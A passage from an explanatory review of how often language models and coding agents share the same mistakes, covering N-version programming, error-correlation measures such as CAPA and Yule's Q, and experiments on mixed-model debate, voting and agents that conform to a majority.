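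The critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students at UCLA, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led study with 20 programs, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that failures weren't independent.

Voting still reduced failures a great deal. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, so correlation removed much of the theoretical gain. In the NASA study, voting in threes cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

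These are averages, but a buyer gets one particular set of programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. They also doubt that anyone can say in general whether a second version is a better investment than more work on the first. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more thorough testing.

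### The same program, written by agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents. They used five coding tools and 23 models, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. There were again more joint failures than expected under independence, 429 compared with 115.

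That ratio is lower than the students' ratio of about ten to one, which might suggest that the agents' mistakes were less alike. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, pushed up the expected number. The effect of voting gives a better idea of how much the programs had in common:

| Average failures per million inputs | Programs by students | Programs by agents |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
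| One program, leaving out the worst | 358 | 173 |
| Majority of three, from all programs | about 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but they gained much less from voting. Most of their gain came from outvoting the one very bad program.

Much of the rest comes from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs of programs in which both failed at least once. When the two programs came from different coding tools, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when they came from the same tool. Using different tools, which usually also meant using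 models from different developers, therefore made only a modest difference.

Voting did make failure-free results more common, with 68% of all possible sets of three never failing, compared with 56% of single programs. The experiment covers one small task, and Ron and colleagues ran each combination of tool, model and language only once. They list shared training data as a possible reason for the overlap. The students had shared some courses and perhaps some textbooks, whereas models train on much of the same text, and copies of one model share everything they learned in training.

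### Objecting without a social price

People playing devil's advocate may struggle to argue for something they don't believe, as Han and Martelaro note in their review of earlier work, and may end up disliked or isolated if they keep objecting. These social consequences don't affect an AI agent. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system posted counterarguments in groups of three senior members and one junior. The counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied, so an AI objector doesn't necessarily make discussion among people less pleasant.

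Having no colleagues to offend doesn't by itself make agents independent. The agents that Mansuri and colleagues studied often kept dissent to themselves, and agents may reach agreement more readily than people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and replaced each participant with an agent that started from that person's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. When agents running a DeepSeek model replaced the people in those groups, the figure was 85% in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

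Agents in the two modes seem to have agreed for different reasons. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the original puzzle, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on reading those messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%. A devil's advocate might slow down the chat agents by breaking up an early majority. It would have less opportunity to do this with the reasoning agents, which mostly reached the same answer without discussion.

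In Nemeth's experiments, people discounted arguments when they knew that the devil's advocate role was assigned. A developer can hide the assignment from the other agents, which might make them take the objection more seriously, but they would then also do so when the team's answer was right.

The pilot experiment suggests another way to find a dissenter. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked for everyone's preference in private before they formed the groups. If a developer does the same with agents and their answers differ, each agent can argue for its own answer, and none has to pretend to disagree. But if all the agents run on one model, they may well give the same wrong answer, leaving the team without a sincere dissenter.

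## How often models from different developers make the same mistake

Adding a model from another developer might provide sincere dissent, but only if models from different developers tend to make different mistakes. Researchers measure this by giving many models the same questions separately and comparing their errors.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. On Helm the average was 60%. Each question there has three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and pairs matched 42% of the time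 instead of the 13% expected by chance. (Chance is a low bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.)

Some newer tests give even higher figures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which traits go with higher agreement on questions that both models got wrong. Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On Helm, then, picking strong models raised agreement by much more than picking different companies lowered it, though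 strong models still make fewer mistakes in total.

Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

### A measure adjusted for chance

Measuring agreement on wrong answers leaves out questions that only one model gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that covers every question and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

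1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Calculate the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. They can both be right, or they can both be wrong and land on the same wrong option by luck.
3. Subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement, and divide by the largest excess possible.

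CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.8. Unrelated models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65% of questions. If these two agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means the models are unrelated and 1 means they always agree.

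Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA on both question sets, and shared developers can't explain this trend.

### How much a change of developer helps

Chen measured error correlation among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation was 0.528 for two models from the same developer and 0.459 for two from different developers. On a harder set, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380.

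A small formula shows what these correlations mean for joint mistakes. If two models are each wrong on a share *p* of questions, then

share on which both are wrong = *p*² + correlation × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies it to models that are each wrong on 20% of questions. The table's first and last correlations come from a separate comparison, in which Chen asked one strong model the same questions repeatedly and tested six different models of similar accuracy.

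| Pair | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from one model | 0.80 | 16.8% |
| Two models from one developer, mixed set | 0.528 | 12.4% |
| Two models from different developers, mixed set | 0.459 | 11.3% |
| Two of six models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 10.7% |

If the models erred independently, both would be wrong on 4%. Most of the available improvement seems to come from adding a second model, and rather little from choosing one from a different developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families.

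A lower correlation may not reduce joint mistakes if the second model is also less accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. They read the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it makes sense to test the pair one plans to use.

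Models in larger panels also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" were probably minority opinions.

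Similarity in how two models write may predict their shared mistakes better than whether they come from the same developer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the replies of 38 models to open-ended prompts. Two replies with similar patterns of text compress better together than apart. On all ten question sets, pairs of models whose replies had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers, even after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22), but the method doesn't need an answer key.

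### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise figures can't determine the all-wrong rate *w*, which limits any method that selects one of the models' answers. Chen therefore counted joint failures directly:

| Questions | Models | All models wrong | 95% interval for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
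| Graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | below 3% |
| GPQA, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

The 67 models came from 21 developers. Any smaller team drawn from them would have had a *w* of at least 5.2% on the mathematics problems, because its members would all have missed every question that all 67 missed. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%, less than half the observed rate.

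Some of the 17 joint failures may not be real mistakes. The best single model scored only 83.6% on these problems, which is low for a leading model of 2026. Chen left out model variants that reason at length, and the grading program could mark a correct answer wrong if it failed to extract it properly. The programming result is based on fewer joint failures but is better protected against grading errors, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution.

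The two GPQA rows use questions from the same set, and the 79 questions in the last row had no joint failures when asked as multiple choice. Removing the options made the questions harder, with average accuracy falling from 66% to 51% on the models and questions common to both runs. It also removed lucky guesses. If 18 models know nothing and each picks one of four options at random, at least one is right 99.4% of the time. A low *w* on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that any model knew the answer. Agents mostly work without listed options, so the written version is probably the better guide, though its *w* depends on the grading. Five models judged the answers by majority vote. *w* would have been 3.8% if one judge's acceptance had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had needed to accept an answer.

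### Why the errors overlap

Errors in a test's answer key are one possible cause. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake, and this affects accurate models most. Suppose that 2% of the answers in the key to a four-option test are wrong, and that two models make independent mistakes and choose among the wrong options at random. If each model really gets 60% of questions right, they give the same answer on 35% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both. If each gets 90% right, they give the same answer on 68%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both are now ones they answered correctly. CAPA also rises, from 0.01 to 0.14. Faulty keys could therefore produce some of the similarity that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found among accurate models.

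Some benchmark questions are faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in MMLU-Pro, one of the two question sets that Goel and colleagues used, carried over into later tests built from it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of the questions in a test of image understanding, every readable answer from three models was the same option, but the answer key gave a different one. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that twelve models all got wrong, including one that refers to a figure missing from the dataset. No clinician has checked these 107 questions, so it isn't clear how many are faulty.

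But faulty answer keys don't explain all the shared mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors, and removing these changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Forecasting is another check, because events settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

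Overlapping training text is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, because models can learn the same conventions from it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six GPQA questions on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. On one, they made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. On another, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram, which is a difference in units more than a false belief. These cases fit the explanation but don't prove it, since none of them shows where a model learned its convention.

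The evidence on tuning is somewhat more direct. Goel and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones. Similar instruction data could explain the rise, but the researchers didn't vary the data to test this. A different architecture may make shared mistakes slightly less common. The tuned version of Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the usual transformer design, scored only 0.07 with the tuned Llama. Still, Goel and colleagues suspect that architecture matters less than training data and tuning.

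Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which could pass on mistakes directly. There is little evidence for this cause here. It could explain why the Google and Writer models are nearly identical, but so could an undisclosed common base model.

Shared difficulty is harder to separate from the other causes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* attributed most of the association between models' errors to it. Kohli found that it explained only 7% of how far the panel fell short of independent voting, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people can still be hard for models.

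### Agents on longer tasks

Newer tests of agents record whether a task succeeded, which is less informative than recording the wrong answer an agent gave, because two agents can fail the same task by making different mistakes.

*DeltaScience* (2026) gave 65 scientific tasks to eleven agent systems, two of which ran on versions of GPT-6.2. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.60 across tasks, and all eleven failed six tasks (9%). Choosing the best system for each task would have scored 69.6 out of 100, compared with 61.3 for the best single system. Changing the software around one model made a difference of 11 points, so two agents can differ considerably even if they run on the same model.

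*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models on 157 simulated household and science tasks. The best model, OpenAI's Astra, completed 126. Adding Google's Gemini 4 Argon raised the number completed by at least one model to 137, and adding the other eight raised it to 142. Eight of the 15 tasks that no model completed involved sitting, so those eight failures may reflect one missing skill or a quirk of the simulator instead of many separate mistakes.

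Combined totals like these exaggerate the benefit of mixing models, because each model had only one attempt. A second attempt by Astra might also have succeeded where the first failed. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 100 simulated office tasks. The best agent, which used Astra 6.2, succeeded in 68% of runs but completed 84% of tasks at least once in three runs. A fair comparison would give a single model as many attempts as the mixed pool.

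In all these measurements, the models and agents answered without seeing one another's answers, so the results don't show how often a mistake spreads from one to another. Two models that make different mistakes separately may agree on one of them after a discussion, and a model that was right may abandon its answer, as copies of one small model often did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Comparing separate answers can't show whether an agent running on another developer's model would be more likely to keep a correct answer when another agent argues against it.

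## Experiments with teams of mixed models

Experiments in which agents running different models read one another's answers have given conflicting results. In one, a single agent running a different model raised its teammates' accuracy from 42% to 71%. In others, most mixed-model teams did worse than teams made up entirely of copies of their best model.

A mixed-model team can do better than a same-model team for several reasons. One member may simply be stronger, so the others can take over its answers. The members may make different mistakes, so a vote cancels more of them. Or the discussion may be better, because agents read arguments that their own model wouldn't have produced. A stronger member would help even if it came from the same developer, so a gain from strength is no argument for mixing. Whether an experiment can separate these explanations depends on what it compares:

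| Comparison | What could explain a gain |
|---|---|
| A team with and without a stronger newcomer from another model family | Strength, different mistakes or better discussion |
| A newcomer from another family and an equally strong one from the same family | Different mistakes or better discussion |
| Pooled votes from several models and as many votes from the best one | Different mistakes |
| Debate among several models and pooled votes from the same models | Better discussion |

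### A newcomer that was also stronger

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, gave 262 hard competition mathematics problems to teams of three agents. The agents debated each problem and could revise their answers four times. The same-model team ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an older Meta model. In the mixed-model team, an agent on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took the place of one Llama agent. The table shows how the Llama agents did in each team:

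| Llama agents | In the same-model team | With gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the discussion | 44.3% | 43.8% |
| Changed to a right answer in the first exchange | 1.3% | 27.3% |
| Changed to a wrong answer in the first exchange | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Harmful share of these changes | 89% | 35% |
| Right at the end | 41.8% | 71.1% |

The harmful share fell because the Llama agents corrected themselves far more often. They didn't get better at avoiding harmful revisions, which actually became slightly more common. (These include changes from one wrong answer to another.)

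Nilayam and colleagues don't report how accurate gpt-oss was alone, but another of their set-ups allows a rough estimate. One Llama agent and one gpt-oss agent worked with an unreliable third agent, and after the first exchange the Llama and gpt-oss agents averaged 76.3% accuracy. Llama agents working without the unreliable agent were right 69.8% of the time, and the Llama agent in this team probably did no better. If so, gpt-oss must have been right at least 83% of the time, almost twice as often as the Llama agents were at the start.

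The same calculation works for teams built on GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, where the harmful share fell only from 74% to 59%:

| Original model | Accuracy before discussion | Estimated accuracy of gpt-oss | Gain in final accuracy from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44% | 83% | 29 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 81% | 7 points |

The gain was large where the newcomer was much stronger and small where it was only slightly stronger. The GPT-4.1 agents finished at 81.4%, about as accurate as gpt-oss itself. One would expect this if weaker agents mostly adopted a stronger agent's answers. The newcomer may also have helped by making different mistakes from the rest of the team, but Nilayam and colleagues didn't test a newcomer of equal strength, which would be needed to show that. They also put a two-billion-parameter Google model in a team of one-billion-parameter Meta models working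 on school mathematics. Final accuracy rose from 40.1% to 43.7%, but it is hard to say why without knowing the Google model's own accuracy.

The same-model team was probably easy to beat for another reason. Nilayam and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum, which tends to make copies of one model give nearly identical answers. Three such agents have little to correct in one another's work. With more randomness, the same-model team might have had more disagreements to learn from.

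An unreliable newcomer erased the gain and left the Llama agents less accurate than in the same-model team. They changed their answers about as often for the unreliable newcomer as for the reliable one (44% versus 42% of the time in the first exchange). They seem to have responded to disagreement without judging well who was right, so better discussion probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

### Comparing with the best member's own team

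A mixed-model team that beats its weaker member's model may still lose to its stronger one. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared mixed-model teams with both the worst and the best same-model team. They used small models with seven to eight billion parameters and three forms of debate: the standard one, an adversarial one in which one agent has to contradict another, and one in which each agent uses a different method of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three text tests and three tests with images:

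| Debate and type of question | Worst same-model team | Mixed-model team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Adversarial, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Different methods, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Standard, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Different methods, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

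Four of the six mixed-model teams scored between the worst and the best same-model team, one tied with the best, and one beat it. The team that beat it used adversarial debate on image questions and scored 49.6%, well below the 61.9% that mixed models scored on image questions in standard debate.

All six mixed-model teams were much closer in performance to the best same-model team than to the worst. Mixing therefore limited the harm from picking a weak model, which is useful when a developer can't test the candidates on the task in advance. With such testing, the developer would usually have done at least as well using copies of the best model.

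The choice of comparison team explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the gain with gpt-oss. Nilayam and colleagues compared their mixed-model team with copies of its weaker model. Three copies of gpt-oss would probably have scored above 80%, while the Llama agents in the mixed-model team ended at 71%. Mixing might well have looked like a loss if the comparison had been with copies of the stronger model.

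Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also compared mixed-model teams with the best same-model team. Each mixed team had ten agents, five on each of two small models. The agents answered 100 questions from a test of mathematics problems with unusually large numbers and 100 from a test of university-level multiple-choice questions. In one condition, all ten read one another's answers over three rounds. In the other, each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others', and the team voted at the end.

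| Models and test | Mixed, with discussion | Best same-model team, with discussion | Mixed, no contact | Best same-model team, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, mathematics | 33.7% | 58.8% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, multiple choice | 48.3% | 60.7% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, mathematics | 62.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, multiple choice | 48.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 65.3% |

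The mixed-model team did worse in six of the eight comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons come from only two pairs of models, and half involve no discussion.

Moreover, the biggest loss probably has little to do with mixing models. Before the Qwen and Llama agents exchanged any messages, at least one of the ten was right on only 19.3% of the mathematics problems, so agents misleading one another can't explain this low figure. A single Qwen agent was right on 25.6% in the main experiment, and adding Llama agents to the team's five Qwen agents can't make it less likely that at least one agent is right. The mixed-model team may have had harder problems, since it answered only 100 while the Qwen team answered 1,017.

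The one large gain, for Llama and Ministral on mathematics, is smaller when measured against agents that worked without discussion. The mixed-model team scored 62.0%, which is 23 points above the best same-model debate but only 14 points above a team of Ministral agents that had no contact with each other (48.3%). When Ministral agents discussed mathematics with copies of themselves, they abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading the others' answers, and the team scored 20.7%.

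### Discussion or more votes

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested each mixed-model team both with and without discussion, so their table also shows the effect of discussion when the models stay the same. Discussion raised accuracy by 12 points for the Llama and Ministral team on mathematics and lowered it by 1.3 to 6.5 points in the other three cases. Mixing models also did little to reduce conformity. After discussion, 65 to 85% of answers in mixed-model teams matched the most common answer among the agent's colleagues in the previous round, similar to the share in most same-model teams.

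Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They formed 80 teams of three different models from a pool of 19 open-weight models, most of them small, and gave each team 100 questions from each of four tests. The procedure was as follows:

1. In the debate, each of the three agents answers once and then revises twice after reading the others' answers. This produces nine answers per question, and the team votes on the last three.
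2. In the control, each of the three models answers the question three times without seeing any other answer. This also produces nine answers, and all nine count as votes.

Debate and pooled votes use the same models and the same number of answers, so neither a stronger member nor different mistakes can explain a difference between them. Debate scored 88.4% and pooled votes 89.4%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and a repeat with new questions gave almost the same result. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 combinations of team and test. If anything, the comparison gave debate an advantage, because debating agents use extra computation to read one another's answers.

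In debate, mixed-model teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, while same-model teams overturned 43%. This does not necessarily mean that mixed teams discuss better, because the agent that overturns a wrong majority may simply be the strongest in the team. Ferreira and colleagues also found that pooling votes from the same number of answers was at least as accurate as debate. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten teams that they tested with different numbers of rounds, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and hardly changed after that.

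The results weren't the same for every kind of team:

| Members | Debate | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Three middling models | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| One middling and two weak models | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| Three weak models | 75.6% | 76.7% |

The small advantage of debate among strong models was statistically significant. This fits the model by Mansuri and colleagues, in which open disagreement helps only if agents who reconsider tend to move towards the right answer. Strong models probably do this more often. Teams of five agents running on four different models did about equally well with debate and pooled votes. When two of the five agents ran on the weakest model, debate scored 2.8 points higher than pooled votes on a test of academic knowledge but 1.3 points lower on school mathematics.

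Accuracy depended mainly on how strong the members were. A rough comparison suggests that mixing strong models added one or two points over a typical strong model, but nothing over the best one. Seven of the 19 models averaged more than 90% when they answered once, and these are probably much the same models that Ferreira and colleagues classed as strong. With nine votes from the same model, these seven averaged 91.7%, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 93.5%. Mixed teams of three strong models reached 93.2% with nine votes.

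Technical limits can distort comparisons like these and may account for some of the disagreement between studies. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the record of a debate grew with every round, and for five models it sometimes left no room for a final answer. The grading program counted these missing answers as wrong. Before the researchers corrected this, same-model debate appeared to score 1.8 points below votes with the same randomness settings. Afterwards, the difference was less than 0.1 points. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each answer to 350 tokens, 82% of the Ministral agents' answers in the last round of multiple-choice debates were cut off before giving a final choice. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased the team's accuracy from 41% to 62%.

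### Choosing members whose mistakes differ

If much of the benefit of mixing can come from voting, it makes sense to choose models that make different mistakes. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, tested a way to do this. They had 11 small models from different developers answer practice questions, then selected a team of three for each test.

The method measures how far two models fail on the same questions with a statistic called Yule's Q. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both models are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, while each is the only one right on another 10. Then

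Q = (70 × 10 − 10 × 10) / (70 × 10 + 10 × 10) = 0.75

A value of 0 means that the models' failures are unrelated, and 1 is the highest possible value. The method also measures how differently the models spread their probabilities over the answer options, since two models can choose the same option with very different confidence. It puts these measures and the members' average accuracy on a common scale and adds them, with weights of 1 for accuracy, 0.13 for difference in failures and 0.05 for difference in probabilities. A weak model therefore has to be very different from the others to be selected for the team.

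The selected models answered new questions without any discussion, and a program combined their answers. Average accuracy on seven tests was:

| Source of the three answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best single model, asked three times | 71.9% |
| Three models chosen at random | 71.9% |
| The three most accurate models | 74.7% |
| Three models chosen for accuracy and different mistakes | 75.5% |

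The gain from using the three most accurate models instead of the best single model is the clearest sign here that a team benefits when its members make different mistakes. Discussion can't explain the gain, because the models didn't discuss anything. A stronger member can't explain it either, because the single model was already the one that had done best on the practice questions.

This 2.8-point gain may be somewhat overstated. Each model had to pick an option immediately, without reasoning. The single model's three answers were drawn at random from its probabilities, so they sometimes missed its most probable option, while the program that combined the mixed-model team's answers used the probabilities directly. For the figures in the table, the program had also learned from the practice questions how much weight to give each model. The learned weights weren't essential, though, because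 averaging the probabilities of the three most accurate models gave 74.8%.

Selecting models that make different mistakes added much less, 0.8 points on average. Teng and colleagues' method picked the three most accurate models anyway on four of the seven tests. On the other three, where it replaced one of them, the average gain was 1.9 points. On six further tests, the average gain was 0.3 points. For a developer with limited time, finding out which models are accurate seems far more valuable than finding out which accurate ones differ most in their mistakes.

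The trade-off between strength and difference is easier to calculate for estimates of quantities, because a program can average them. The error correlations from the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between models, can serve as an example. If all estimates are equally accurate on average and their errors have correlation ρ, then

mean squared error of the average of *n* estimates = mean squared error of one × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) / *n*

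With nine answers from one model, the squared error falls to 92% of its original value, so the typical error (its square root) falls by only 4%. With nine equally accurate models, the squared error falls to 64% and the typical error falls by 20%, without any discussion between the models.

But a second model is rarely exactly as accurate as the first. Suppose its typical error is *k* times as large. Averaging one estimate from each model beats averaging two from the better model only if

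1 + *k*² + 2 × 0.59 × *k* < 2 + 2 × 0.91

This holds as long as *k* is below about 1.19, so a partner from another family can have a typical error up to about 19% larger and still be the better choice. Beyond that, a second answer from the better model helps more, even though it mostly repeats the first answer's mistakes. If the average gave the weaker model less weight, that model's error could be larger still before it stopped being the better partner.

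### When two different models agree

Different models can also be useful without improving the answer directly, if their agreement shows which answers are safe to accept. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, use agreement between two models to decide how much further work a question needs:

1. Two different models, here Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, answer separately. If they agree, the procedure stops and returns their answer.
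2. If they disagree, they debate until they agree, reach a round limit, or spend two rounds in a row either keeping their positions or swapping them.
3. If they still disagree, further agents vote. Some answer from scratch, and others read a summary of the debate first.

Liu and colleagues report that more than 75% of the answers on which the two models initially agreed were right. This isn't very informative by itself, because Llama alone averaged 76% on the six tests and Qwen 75%. To judge the value of agreement, readers would also need to know how often the models were right when they disagreed, and how often one model would have been right when two of its own answers agreed.

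In the earlier example based on Chen's error correlations, two models from different developers were each right on 80% of questions and both wrong on 11.3%, so both were right on 71.3%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the joint failures, as Kim and colleagues found on Helm, they agree on a wrong answer for 6.8% of questions. An answer they agree on would therefore be right with probability 71.3 / (71.3 + 6.8), or 91%, compared with 80% for one model alone.

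Agreement between two answers from the same model is less informative. In the same example, both answers were wrong on 16.8% of questions and therefore both right on 76.8%. If the two wrong answers matched nine times in ten, matching answers would be right only 84% of the time. Nine in ten is a guess, but wrong answers from one model very likely match more often than wrong answers from different models do.

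The complete procedure scored 0.3 to 4.6 points higher than the better of the two same-model debates on five tests, but lower on a sixth, made up of algebra questions. These results can't show how much the second model contributed, because the procedure also changed the stopping rule, the number of agents and the voting method.

Stopping at agreement also limits accuracy. In the example, the two different models agree on a wrong answer for 6.8% of questions, and those answers never reach the debate or the additional agents. This share would be higher if both models had read the same misleading source, such as the old notice in the river case.

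## Experiments with agents told to disagree

When every agent in a team gives the same wrong answer, the team sees no disagreement that would prompt it to check. A developer can try to create disagreement without adding a second model, either by asking every agent not to follow the majority or by assigning one agent to object. Asking agents to be candid is more likely to help if those that switch to the majority's answer still retain some trace of their original one.

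### Traces of the abandoned answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such traces in four open-weight models. Their questions take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid, and nobody in the conversation mentions Spain.

1. An agent answers alone. Only questions that it gets right go on to the next step.
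2. Three scripted colleagues all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The agent answers again. At that moment, the researchers translate its internal state into words with the Jacobian lens, a method that picks out words the model is close to producing.

Ni and Zou measured how often the unspoken middle step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated name. A result near 0 means that the lens found no trace of the middle step, and 1 is the maximum. The table shows this score for agents that gave in, with their own earlier answer either visible to them or hidden:

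| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Trace, visible | Trace, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that had just repeated the majority's answer still carried the premise of the right answer. In Llama, the trace of that premise was negligible until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. Hiding it also made the smaller Qwen model give in to the majority on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Trimming old answers from agents' context to save space might therefore make some agents much easier to sway.

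Ni and Zou point out that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. They also took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state towards the right premise. In the smaller Qwen model, this made the original answer the most likely next word in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. In free debates among three copies of each model, a vote based on the agents' hidden answers, as read by the lens, was no more accurate after the first exchange than a vote based on their stated answers.

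### Changes of mind without a majority

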